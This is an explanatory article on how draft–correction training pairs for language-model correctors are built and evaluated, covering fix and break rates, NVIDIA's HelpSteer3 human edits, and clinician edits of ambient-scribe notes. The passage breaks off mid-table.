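# How draft–correction training pairs are made for language model correctors

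## What a draft–correction pair is and what it teaches

A corrector is a language model that reads a question and a draft answer, usually written by another model, and writes a better answer. The task has a history in machine translation, where it is called automatic post-editing. The organisers of the WMT translation competitions gave entrants translations from an undisclosed system along with human edits of them, and the entrants trained models to make similar edits. Human edits are scarce, though, and developers now get many of their edits from language models instead, as *North Small Translate* (2026) reports in describing Cohere's translation model. Correctors are now also used on chatbot answers, speech transcripts and computer code.

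In every field, each training example pairs a draft with the text the corrector should write after reading it. The drafter is the model that writes the drafts. The source of corrections is the person, model, dataset or selection rule that supplies the improved texts. Most differences between correctors come from the choice of drafter and source of corrections.

### The pair and its loss

Each training example has three parts: a question x, a draft y and a correction y′. Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which means adjusting the model so that it gives high probability to a set of example outputs. For a single example the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

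−log p(y′ | x, y)

where p(y′ | x, y) is the probability that the corrector assigns to the correction after reading the question and the draft. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so this probability is a product over tokens and the loss is a sum with one term per token. It is zero if the corrector was certain of y′ and grows without limit as the probability falls. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, train a corrector for chatbot answers on exactly this loss, and they remark that it takes a one-line change to standard fine-tuning code. *Generate Then Correct* (2026) applies a weighted version of it to a small model that repairs structured sentiment labels.

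The formula has no term for whether y′ is right, or even better than y, so that information has to come from the data.

An invented example shows how much the data can differ. Suppose a draft answers the question of how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth with, "The Moon orbits the Earth in about 30 days, which is why its phases repeat every month." The orbit takes about 27.3 days. The phases repeat every 29.5 days because the Earth moves along its own orbit in the meantime. The draft therefore has a wrong number and a weak explanation.

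| Source of the correction | Correction |
|---|---|
| Human editor | The Moon orbits the Earth in about 27 days, which is why its phases repeat every month. |
| Stronger model | The Moon takes about 27.3 days to orbit the Earth. Its phases repeat every 29.5 days, because the Earth is moving too. |
| Reference answer in a dataset | 27.3 days |
| Higher-scoring sample from the drafter | It takes the Moon roughly four weeks to go once around the Earth. |

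The editor corrected the number but not the explanation. A corrector trained on many such edits will mostly copy the draft and change a few words. The stronger model discarded the draft and wrote a new answer, and a corrector trained on its answers will tend to do the same. The reference answer existed before the draft, and once the question is fixed, the draft carries no information about it. A corrector trained on reference answers therefore gets the lowest loss by ignoring the draft and answering the question from scratch. Much the same is true of the higher-scoring sample, because the drafter wrote it without using the draft, and a value function (a rule or model that gives each answer a score) selected it.

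Planting an error produces the correction before the draft. The maker of the pair starts with a correct sentence, such as "The Moon orbits the Earth in about 27 days", and uses a rule or a model to introduce an error, perhaps changing "27" to "37". The damaged sentence becomes the draft and the original becomes the correction. The correction is as good as the source text and requires no further work, but it is unclear whether any real drafter would write 37.

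Some drafts need no correction, so a corrector must also learn to leave drafts unchanged. It usually learns this from identity pairs, in which the correction is a copy of the draft. Ji and colleagues train first on identity pairs alone, as a warm-up, and then on real corrections. *Generate Then Correct* can give identity pairs a separate weight in the loss, but by default it weights them the same as drafts with errors. The share of identity pairs matters most where the corrector cannot tell good drafts from bad. If 30% of the drafts in a group it cannot tell apart are paired with identical corrections, the loss is lowest when the corrector copies drafts in that group 30% of the time, whether or not they are correct.

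### Why the source sets a limit

For a given question x and draft y, the source produces corrections y′ with some distribution s(y′ | x, y). With unlimited data, the average loss is the cross-entropy between s and the corrector's distribution p, which equals the entropy of s plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from s. Training cannot change the entropy of s, and the divergence is zero only if p equals s. An ideal corrector with unlimited capacity would therefore reproduce the source's corrections, including the bad ones, at the same frequencies, and its average quality would equal the source's by any measure.

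Training on several sources does not by itself make a student better than the best of them, because the student learns their mixture and an average cannot exceed its largest member. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves this for imitation in general, assuming that every expert is equally likely to label any given input. Under that assumption, a learner that minimises cross-entropy and then samples from what it has learned never outscores the best expert behind its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that if the experts instead write mostly about what they know, a student can beat each of them by learning each topic from the right expert.

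The argument has gaps that a developer can exploit, most obviously by discarding poor corrections before training. For *North Small Translate*, a stronger language model edits a base system's translations, an automatic judge scores each translation before and after, and the pair is kept only if the score rises. The student then learns only from edits the judge rated as improvements, so the method depends on how reliable the judge is. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that retrain repeatedly on their own filtered output. The models improve at first, then drift toward the filter's standard of correctness; unless the filter is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and may reverse. Most correctors train only once or a few times, so the early gains are more relevant to them, but filtering doesn't always produce even those.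 *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) cites a comparison in which filtering programs with model-written tests gave no improvement over not filtering.

As a side effect, the filter in *North Small Translate* also removes every identity pair, because a draft that needed no change cannot improve. The remaining pairs contain no examples of leaving a good draft unchanged.

A corrector can make fewer mistakes than the editor it learned from if the editor's mistakes are occasional and different each time. The right correction is then still the most common one, so a corrector that always writes its most probable output will avoid the mistakes. Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks its most probable output. At 1 it samples from the distribution it learned, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most likely option. Zhang and colleagues trained one chess model on games between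 players rated at most 1000 and another on games between players rated at most 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers connect to less diverse data. Abreu and colleagues got a larger effect with simulated experts who each had only 20% of a set of invented facts right. A model trained on text from 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed near the experts' own level at temperature 1.

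All this depends on the mistakes being independent. If all the annotators share a mistaken belief, or a stronger model has a fixed habit, the majority will reflect it, and lowering the temperature only makes the model's habit more likely to appear. Long corrections are also harder to vote on because two editors hardly ever write the same full text, though individual edits do recur. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) samples several corrections of a sentence from one model and keeps the edits that appear often enough, which removes many needless changes without any training.

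Finally, the draft itself can raise the ceiling, which is strictly the quality of what the source writes with the draft in front of it. This can be well above what the source would write alone. Someone who couldn't write a good essay on the Moon may still notice that a 30 in the draft should be 27. A corrector that has learned from such edits keeps the draft's strengths and adds the editor's, which Ji and colleagues call "copy and correct". It can learn this only from corrections that respond to the draft, not from the bare reference answer in the table.

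### Good corrections and the right errors

The imitation argument also assumes that training covers every kind of input the corrector will meet. The loss is an average over the training drafts, so a kind of draft that never occurs among them contributes nothing to it, and the corrector's behaviour on that kind depends on how it generalises. One should therefore assess separately how good the corrections in a set of pairs are and which errors the drafts contain.

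Pairs with planted errors may have flawless corrections but drafts unlike anything a model writes. Drafts that a working model has just produced contain that model's real errors, but someone then has to find the right answers. Error coverage, the share of errors met in use that also occur in the training drafts, can also fall over time. As the drafter improves, it makes different mistakes from those already collected. Some developers respond by sampling on-policy drafts, which are new drafts from the model that the corrector will serve.

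### When correction pays

Suppose a share a of the drafts is right. The corrector makes a share f of the wrong drafts right (the fix rate) and a share b of the right drafts wrong (the break rate). Wrong drafts make up 1 − a of the total, so fixing adds (1 − a)f to accuracy, and breaking takes away ab:

net gain = (1 − a)f − ab

The corrector breaks even when this is zero, which happens at a = f / (f + b). If a is higher than that, the corrector makes results worse overall.

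A corrector with f = 0.20 and b = 0.05 fixes 20% of wrong drafts and breaks 5% of right ones. If half the drafts are right, accuracy rises by 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. If 90% are right, there are fewer errors to fix and more good answers to break, so the change is 0.1 × 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.025, a loss of 2.5 points. The same corrector breaks even when 80% of the drafts are right.

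Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same identity and shows that even a low break rate can lower accuracy when most drafts are already right. If 95% of drafts are right, they outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a break rate above 1/19 (about 5%) lowers accuracy even if the corrector repairs every error. He also gives an example where the result depended on which model helped which. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% alone. After reading worked solutions by a second model, Mistral, it fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers, broke 10 of its 173 right ones, and rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

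Accuracy before and after correction doesn't show how many answers were fixed and how many were broken. Reitich revisits a 2024 result by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. GPT-4 could have broken 8 correct answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all 9 errors, and the totals would be the same.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if f and b stay constant, accuracy converges over repeated rounds of correction to the break-even point, f / (f + b), wherever it started. The corrector in the worked example would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, but would lower it from 90% to 80%. The paper's measurements over five rounds closely match the predicted curves.

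Holding f and b fixed while a changes is a simplification that probably favors the corrector. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) hypothesizes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. If that is right, f falls as the drafter improves, and a test on weak drafts overestimates the break-even point.

Each rate is also the product of two probabilities. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) writes the fix rate as the chance of detecting an error times the chance of repairing it once detected, and the break rate as the chance of a false alarm times the chance that the rewrite then does damage. For molecular formulas, 22% of claims were wrong at the start, 82% of errors were detected, and 97% of those were repaired. These figures predict that 4.5% of claims remain wrong, and the observed figure was 4%.

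A corrector's rate of false alarms depends heavily on what it can consult. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested correctors of speech transcripts on three collections of recordings. The correctors introduced errors into 13% to 32% of their own error-free transcripts when given only the text, but into 1% to 3% when also given the audio. One text-only corrector changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". Some collections had few error-free transcripts, so the exact rates are imprecise, but the gap is wide.

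### Why train a corrector at all

A developer could skip the pairs and ask a capable model to check its own answer. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, built a benchmark of such methods, CorrectBench, and found mixed results. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, added 22.1 points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Reflexion, a related method, lowered scores on school mathematics by 18.8 points when it ran without outside tools. On the same mathematics problems, plain step-by-step prompting with no correction added 5.5 points, slightly more than Self-Refine. Models that already reason at length before answering gained little. The large differences are hard to dismiss, but the small ones mean nothing because each test set had only about 100 questions.

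Tie and colleagues also report fix and break rates for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions fixed 31.6% of wrong answers on GPQA and broke 8.1% of right ones. Both rates were better on HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts, where the method fixed 52.1% and broke 6.7%. But the model's first answers were right 32% of the time on GPQA and 88% on HotpotQA, so the formula gives a gain of about 19 points on GPQA and almost none on HotpotQA.

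Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same spread. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) had models revise their answers without outside help on logic puzzles with easily checked solutions and on BBEH, a broad set of reasoning tasks. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose a server design from the output of a flawed simulator and then review the choice. *AhaPro* (2026) counted answer changes within a single stretch of reasoning about Chinese picture puzzles. The table gives rates calculated from the papers' counts.

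| Model and task | Right at first | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 76% | 73% | 0% | 100% | +17.9 | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35% | 20% | 38% | 34% | −0.5 | Stav and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, server design | 88% | 67% | 1% | 99% | +7.5 | Hwang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, server design | 51% | 20% | 17% | 54% | +1.1 | Hwang and colleagues |
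| Qwen 3.8 Max, picture puzzles | 50% | 23% | 6% | 79% | +8.4 | *AhaPro* |

Qwen 3.8 Max's results nearly match the worked example. GPT-6 Astra did far better, fixing 14 of 21 wrong choices and breaking 1 of 153 right ones. So some current models can correct themselves, although the review in that experiment also let them open files they had skipped the first time, which may explain some of the gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an excellent corrector where it could check its work, but on BBEH multiple choice it broke right answers at nearly twice the rate at which it fixed wrong ones.

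One remedy is to give the model better evidence when it corrects a draft. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) does this without training the model. It retrieves documents for each claim in the draft and accepts a rewrite only if measured factual precision rises. The other remedy is training, which lets the developer work on both rates directly, using identity pairs to keep the break rate low and drafts full of realistic errors to raise the fix rate. The corrector can also be small, and it needs no access to the drafter's internals.

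Training does not guarantee a better corrector, however. Among the fine-tuned correctors that Tie and colleagues tested on school mathematics, one built on a mathematics model scored 27.6 points above the baseline, and one built on Llama 2 scored 15.6 points below it. The comparison is rough because it uses the same baseline figure for several different underlying models. Tie and colleagues attribute the uneven results to narrow fine-tuning data.

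## Edits by paid annotators in HelpSteer3

The most direct way to get corrections is to pay people to edit drafts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA did this for chatbot answers in *HelpSteer3*, using annotators from two contractors, Scale AI and Translated. More than 7,000 people worked on the project, which produced 14,461 edited answers. The researchers used these to train a corrector, the last of three models that work in sequence. The first model writes a draft, the second writes feedback on it, and the corrector rewrites the draft to address the feedback.

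The corrector takes the question x, the draft y and feedback c as input, and its loss on the edited answer y′ is −log p(y′ | x, y, c). Aligner's corrector takes no feedback. People wrote the feedback for the training pairs, but a model generates it when the system is in use, so the quality of the final answer also depends on that model.

### From draft to edit

The questions come from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and cover general topics, science and engineering, programming, and 13 languages other than English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper that uses the same questions and drafts, lists the 17 models that wrote the drafts. All have licences that allow commercial use, and they range from a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4. Two different models answered each question.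 The drafts therefore contain mistakes from both weak and strong models, but only from models that were popular in August 2024.

Three to five annotators then assessed each draft independently. Each annotator wrote two to ten sentences of feedback, starting with a fixed phrase that rated the draft as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Specialist questions went to people with a relevant degree, software engineering experience or fluency in the language. The researchers kept the three assessments that agreed most, reasoning that outliers tend to come from people who misunderstood the task or missed something important.

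Wrong feedback can survive this filter. One draft in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the dataset's public description, is a JavaScript program that scrambles a sentence of at most 20 words. One of the three remaining annotators complains that the program doesn't reverse the order of the words, reverse the letters or enforce the 20-word limit. It does all of these things, and another of the three annotators notes that it enforces the limit. An editor who trusted the first annotator would have tried to fix code that already worked.

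The editors were a separate group from the people who wrote the feedback. Each editor saw the conversation, the draft and the three pieces of feedback, then wrote a new version with a short summary of the changes. For general questions, 44% of the editors were in Mexico, compared with 3% of the people who wrote feedback. Both contractors took steps to stop annotators from using language models.

Some editors disagreed with the feedback and made other changes instead. In a sample of these disagreements, the researchers found that the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. They suspect this is because editors who admit that a draft has a serious flaw must then spend time repairing it, while feedback writers only have to point it out. People who edit a model's answers in their daily work have a different incentive, because they need the result.

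Edits that followed the feedback could be extensive. Editors added an average of 782 characters to answers about code, where drafts in the project average about 2,100 characters. In one of NVIDIA's sample records, a user asks for an explanation of purchase patterns for airlines, and the draft consists of eight database queries with almost no explanation. Two annotators point out that it never explains the patterns. The editor rewrites the answer around six patterns, such as how far ahead customers book, and replaces a date function that the third annotator criticised.

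The new answer is much better, but it has flaws of its own. The word "Conclusion" appears by mistake in a block of code, and one query uses a function in a form that some databases do not accept, although the editor promised better compatibility in the summary. A corrector trained on such edits cannot distinguish these mistakes from the intended changes.

### What the filters remove

Before editing began, the researchers excluded drafts that most annotators had rated either perfectly helpful or not helpful. This saved money, since a perfect draft needs no editing and a useless one is quicker to replace than to fix. It also means that the training data had no identity pairs, in which the correction is the same as the draft, and no drafts so bad that they needed rewriting from scratch.

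The researchers also removed unsafe questions and drafts, so the pairs offer few examples of how to correct a harmful answer. They skipped questions that needed knowledge of events after July 2024 or an answer of more than 2,000 words. Because of the length limit, errors that appear only in very long answers, such as a contradiction between the start and the end of a report, are probably rare in the data.

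The lack of identity pairs matters more because the finished system also pushes the corrector to edit. The feedback model writes ten assessments of each draft. The system discards any with a rating of perfectly helpful, because they suggest no improvement, and passes up to three of the others to the corrector. If nine of the ten have that rating, the corrector receives only the tenth. The corrector is thus likely to rewrite a good draft based on a minority of the assessments, which could raise the break rate. Wang and colleagues do not report fix or break rates.

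GitHub's developers made the opposite choice for a model that suggests changes while a programmer is typing. The training data in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) include about 63,000 tasks, of which about 13,400 call for no edit. In 5,705 of those, the programmer does not want one. Much like a tool that interrupts people, a corrector that reads every answer from a strong drafter needs to learn when not to make changes.

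### Why the corrector copied its drafts

After supervised fine-tuning, the corrector returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even where the feedback described clear problems. No human editor had done this, and one would expect a corrector trained on their edits to change too much.

The researchers suspect that copying the draft is an easy way to get most tokens right. If an editor changes 20 tokens in a 400-token answer, a model that copies the draft still predicts the other 380, or 95%, correctly. The 20 changed tokens therefore make up only a small part of the loss.

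The loss still falls if the model learns to predict the other 20 tokens, so the way it generates text probably also helps explain why it would copy a whole draft. Suppose the corrector cannot tell where the 20 changes belong. Its best option is to give the draft's next token a probability of 95% at every position. Wang and colleagues have the corrector write its most probable token each time, which under these assumptions is always the draft's token, so the output is a perfect copy. If it sampled from the same probabilities instead, it would copy all 400 tokens only about once in a billion attempts. Choosing the most probable output filters out the scattered edits here, just as it can filter out a teacher's scattered mistakes.

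The 5% figure fits a light edit. An editor who adds 782 characters to a code answer changes far more than 5%, so a model that copies the draft gets much less of the correction right.

If uncertainty about where to edit is the cause, feedback that gives the location should help. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide a test in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*. They trained correctors to remove factual errors from summaries, using corrections from GPT-4. One version read every draft without feedback, and about half its training pairs were identity pairs. Another read only drafts that a separate detector had flagged, again without feedback, and trained on no identity pairs. In the full method, the corrector also received feedback that quoted the wrong words and proposed a replacement. The table gives the share of all test summaries that came out unchanged.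 MediaSum is a collection of interviews, and UltraChat is a collection of chatbot conversations.

| What the corrector reads | Llama 2, MediaSum | Llama 3, MediaSum | Llama 2, UltraChat | Llama 3, UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft, no feedback | 95% | 83% | 99% | 91% |
| Flagged drafts, no feedback | 65% | 75% | 86% | 84% |
| Flagged drafts, with feedback on the error | 50% | 50% | 24% | 25% |

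The detector marks about half the MediaSum summaries and a quarter of the UltraChat ones as correct, and these stay unchanged whatever the corrector does. The bottom row is close to that minimum, so the corrector with precise feedback edited nearly every draft it received. Without feedback, the corrector copied roughly 30% to 80% of the flagged drafts, depending on the model and the collection. Identity pairs cannot have caused this copying, because the training data had none.

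Feedback in HelpSteer3 is looser. An annotator may write that an answer is "mostly helpful" but could be more concise, without identifying which passages to change. That may be why 30% of drafts still came back unchanged. Models trained on corrections of their own answers can also end up making no changes.

### Training against copies and bad edits

NVIDIA had not made it clear to its contractors that editors should change only what the feedback called for, so many early edits made other changes. The contractors redid some of these edits, which left 3,274 drafts with two human edits each: a "good" one that followed the feedback and a "bad" one that did not.

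Wang and colleagues used these to train a reward model, a model that reads an answer and gives it a score r. For each draft they made two comparisons. The good edit should score higher than the bad edit, and it should also score higher than the draft itself, which stands in for an edit that changes nothing. The loss is

−log σ(r(good) − r(bad)) − log σ(r(good) − r(draft))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good edit pulls ahead of both alternatives.

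The corrector was then trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote four edits for each draft, and the reward model scored them. Training made an edit more likely if it scored above the average of the other three and less likely if it scored below. For example, if the scores are 2, 1, 1 and −2, and the last belongs to a copy of the draft, the other three average 1.33. The copy scores 3.33 below that average, so it becomes much less likely.

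Scoring the whole answer removes the shortcut, because a copy of the draft gets no credit for sharing 95% of its tokens with the good edit. The corrector also trains on its own outputs, so if it tends to copy, its samples include copies, which receive low scores. After one pass over about 3,000 drafts, the corrector no longer returned drafts unchanged. This stage used three times as much compute as the supervised fine-tuning.

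The reward model learned to recognise edits that follow feedback, and these are not always better. In one of NVIDIA's samples, a chatbot has told a user that Power Gum LLC makes a chewing gum called Power Gum. The user replies "No", and in the draft the chatbot apologises and admits that it made the information up. In the bad edit, the chatbot says it does not know who makes the gum and suggests a web search. In the good edit, it repeats that Power Gum LLC makes the gum and adds that a fishing line has the same name. An annotator had asked for the fishing line to be mentioned, so the good edit follows the feedback better, but it also restores a claim that the chatbot had admitted inventing. NVIDIA acknowledges that a bad edit may still improve the draft.

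The comparisons with unchanged drafts also have a drawback, because the unchanged draft always loses. That is reasonable for these drafts, since the filters had already removed the perfect ones. But the corrector learns to always change something, which is the opposite of what it learns from identity pairs.

A developer could also weaken the copying shortcut without reinforcement learning. *HyperEdit* (2025) adds a second term to the ordinary loss, averaged only over the tokens in the correction that differ from the draft:

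total loss = L(all tokens) + λ · L(changed tokens)

The paper reports that λ = 1 works well across several kinds of text. In the example with 20 changed tokens out of 400, this setting would raise their share of the total weight from 5% to 52.5%, assuming the ordinary loss is also averaged per token. Deleted words get no extra weight because they leave no token in the correction. The method still rewards the model one token at a time, so it has no specific penalty for copying the whole draft.

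### How much the corrector helped

Wang and colleagues tested their system mainly on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, more than half of them about code. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, and the score is the system's win rate. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 simpler questions and adjusts scores for answer length. In the table, the drafter is Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Mean length, in characters, comes from a third test set, MT Bench.

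| System | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 57.6 | 2,200 |
| Feedback model and corrector | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 62.8 | 2,614 |
| The same, no reinforcement learning | 86.4 (84.9–87.9) | 64.4 | 2,284 |
| Corrector trained without feedback | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) | 67.4 | 2,534 |
| Feedback model, drafter edits its own answer | 85.4 (83.8–86.8) | 66.2 | 2,321 |
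| Drafter gives feedback and edits | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) | 64.6 | 3,587 |

Feedback and editing raised the Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 87.0, a gain of about ten questions. All six intervals include 85.6, so the Arena Hard column alone is not enough to rank the systems. The systems may still differ in quality, and comparing them question by question would be a more sensitive test because they all answered the same questions.

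To see the effect of feedback, we should compare the corrector without it, which scored 84.5, with the version in the third row, which scored 86.4. Neither had reinforcement learning, which the corrector without feedback could not use because the reward model judges an edit by whether it follows the feedback. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps on hard questions and is unnecessary on easy ones, where the corrector without feedback scored highest. That is plausible, but the evidence that feedback helps on hard questions is a difference of 1.9 points. Reinforcement learning raised the score on Arena Hard by 0.6 points and lowered it on AlpacaEval by 1.6, so removing the copies did not clearly improve quality.

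Weaker drafters gained much more. With drafts from Llama 3.3 70B, the Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 (59.9–64.9) to 74.8 (73.1–77.2), and with drafts from Gemma 2 27B it rose from 47.5 to 76.2. This fits the arithmetic of fix and break rates, since weaker drafts have more to fix and less to break. The corrector was built from Llama 3.3 70B, but the corrected Gemma drafts scored well above that model's own 62.4, so the corrector probably did more than replace them with the answers Llama would have given.

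Training on the same human edits did not produce a small corrector that improved drafts. Drafts by Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.3 before correction. A feedback model and corrector with 8 billion parameters each lowered the score to 15.8, while the 70-billion-parameter versions raised it to 34.0. Neither pair was trained with reinforcement learning.

The system's best results came from running it many times. With eight drafts per question, 16 useful pieces of feedback on each draft, and a separate model to select the best edited answer, it scored 91.0 (90.0–92.2). Choosing the best of 16 unedited drafts, with similar compute, scored 88.5 (87.3–90.0). A better selection model raised the full system's score to 92.7.

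In a small trial, three in-house annotators compared this large system's answer with the drafter's plain answer on each of 50 general questions. The researchers set aside six questions on which an annotator had found both answers invalid. Of the other 44, the system's answer was rated better on 16, about the same on 21 and worse on 7, and most of the differences were slight. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time. The trial also cannot separate the corrector's contribution from that of the selection model, which chose from eight edited answers.

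## Edits by clinicians using a deployed product

NVIDIA paid for every edit in HelpSteer3. A company whose product drafts text gets edits for free, because its users correct the drafts before relying on them. Medicine now produces many such edits. An "ambient scribe" records a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. The clinician edits and signs the draft, and the hospital's record system keeps both versions. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 71,173 pairs of drafted and final note sections from 241 clinicians at one Californian health system that was piloting Abridge's scribe.

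These pairs have two advantages as training data. The drafts contain the product's own errors, so error coverage should be high until the product changes, and the editors are experts who were present at the encounter and have to sign the note. However, in *Actionable Feedback*, a study from Abridge and two universities, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) argue that a model cannot learn many of these edits. In a collection of 30,000 real encounters, they estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain information that the model had no access to.

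### Three distinctions between edits

Most edits concern medical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edited passages. Of these, 40.0% changed information about a test or procedure, 30.3% about a symptom and 27.3% about a medication. A passage could count in more than one category. In one edit, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day).

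A clinician may change a note in many places for different reasons, so Jeong and colleagues first split each pair into atomic edits. An atomic edit is the smallest change to the text that comes from a single intention. If a clinician shortens "the patient had a fever and cough" to "the patient had a fever" because the cough is unsupported, that is one atomic edit. Turning the same paragraph into a list is another. Three distinctions then apply to each edit:

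- Clinical edits change medical content, as when "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin". Non-clinical edits change only the form, as when "year old" becomes "y.o."
- A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input supports it. For example, a clinician may add a consultation that earlier notes record but the draft left out. The edit is ungrounded if the clinician relied on something else, such as a recent laboratory result that never reached the model.
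- General edits (the paper calls them "global") are those that most clinicians would make, such as correcting a wrong diagnosis. Personal edits reflect one clinician's habits, such as a preference for lists over paragraphs.

An ungrounded edit can be perfectly true, since the distinction depends only on what the model could read.

Clinicians' editing habits differ a great deal. Cho and colleagues grouped 207 clinicians by how they edited everyday terms in the drafts. The 175 moderate editors cut an average of 16.5 such terms per section, the 28 heavy editors averaged 133, and the other four left their drafts essentially unchanged. Those four would supply identity pairs, but a clinician who accepts every draft may not be reading closely.

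### How common ungrounded edits are

The 45% figure comes from two steps. A language model compared drafts, edits and inputs, and flagged 57% of notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 encounters by hand and confirmed 80%, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. With so few checked, the confirmed share could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, which puts the estimate between a third and a half. The calculation also assumes that the unflagged notes contain no ungrounded edits, so the estimate is too low if the model missed any.

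Interviews with clinicians make a high figure plausible. Guo, Hu and colleagues asked 30 users of Abridge's scribe why they edit its drafts (*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 2026). Oncologists said billing rules require more detail about consent than they would naturally say to a patient, so that detail is missing from the recording. Another clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) similarly found that edits added hedging more often than they removed it. A model could learn to hedge in general, but it might not identify which diagnoses the clinician doubts.

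Even experts' edits do not always improve a note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians often edited notes that an AI system had written after simulated consultations, but independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including diagnoses and treatment plans.

### Why an ungrounded edit teaches a model to invent

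Suppose clinicians add a potassium level to 60% of the summaries of a certain kind, and four values are equally common. The clinicians have seen the laboratory result, but the model has not. Its loss is lowest if it adds a potassium level 60% of the time and picks each of the four values equally often. The values it adds are then right only one time in four, although the clinicians' values were always right. If the model always writes its most probable output, it may add a level to every summary, even when no one measured it.

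In general, let z be what the clinician knows and the model does not. The clinician's corrections follow a distribution s(y′ | x, y, z), but the model can learn only its average over z:

s(y′ | x, y) = Σ P(z | x, y) · s(y′ | x, y, z)

A correction sampled from this average would suit some patient with similar notes, but perhaps not this one. Even a perfect imitator, which would normally match the quality of its source, does worse here because whether the correction is true depends on z. More data of the same kind will not help. Personal edits have the same structure, with z as the clinician's taste. A model that learns from them mixes several people's styles, which is usually less dangerous than making up a laboratory result.

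### A dataset with simulated edits

Hospitals cannot easily publish real edits, so Jeong and colleagues built a semi-synthetic dataset covering 5,821 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. The task is to summarise a patient's hospital stay from all the notes written before discharge. Three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts.

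GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary that a clinician had written for the same patient, changing first the medical content and then the style. Every added fact therefore comes from a clinician, and some of these facts do not appear in the earlier notes. A model classified about 28% of the edits to Llama's drafts as ungrounded.

Nurse practitioners checked one edit from each of 25 pairs, with three people judging each edit, and found all 25 reasonable. Twenty-one agreed with the clinician's summary, and the other four did not change medical content. The check was small, and even if 11% of all the edits were unreasonable, a sample of 25 would include no unreasonable edits about one time in twenty.

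The simulated edits lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, although GPT-5.5 was instructed to keep the length similar. The clinicians in Cho and colleagues' study instead trimmed their drafts, and their final notes contained 29% fewer clinical terms. Part of the difference may come from the task and the weaker drafters, but the simulated edits are closer to rewrites than to the trimming that busy clinicians do.

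### Training on raw and filtered edits

Jeong and colleagues trained each of the three models to write the edited summary directly from the notes. They compared raw edits with two filtered versions. In the first, GPT-5.5 classified every atomic edit and undid only the ungrounded ones. In the second, it also undid the personal edits.

The table gives results for two of the models. Coverage is the share of claims in the clinician's summary that the model's summary also contains, excluding claims that the notes do not support. The term match compares medical terms in the two summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. Support is the share of the model's claims that the notes support, and accuracy is a rating from 1 to 5.

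| Model and training data | Coverage | Term match | Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no training | 17% | 0.25 | 90% | 3.4 |
| Qwen, raw edits | 33% | 0.38 | 75% | 1.9 |
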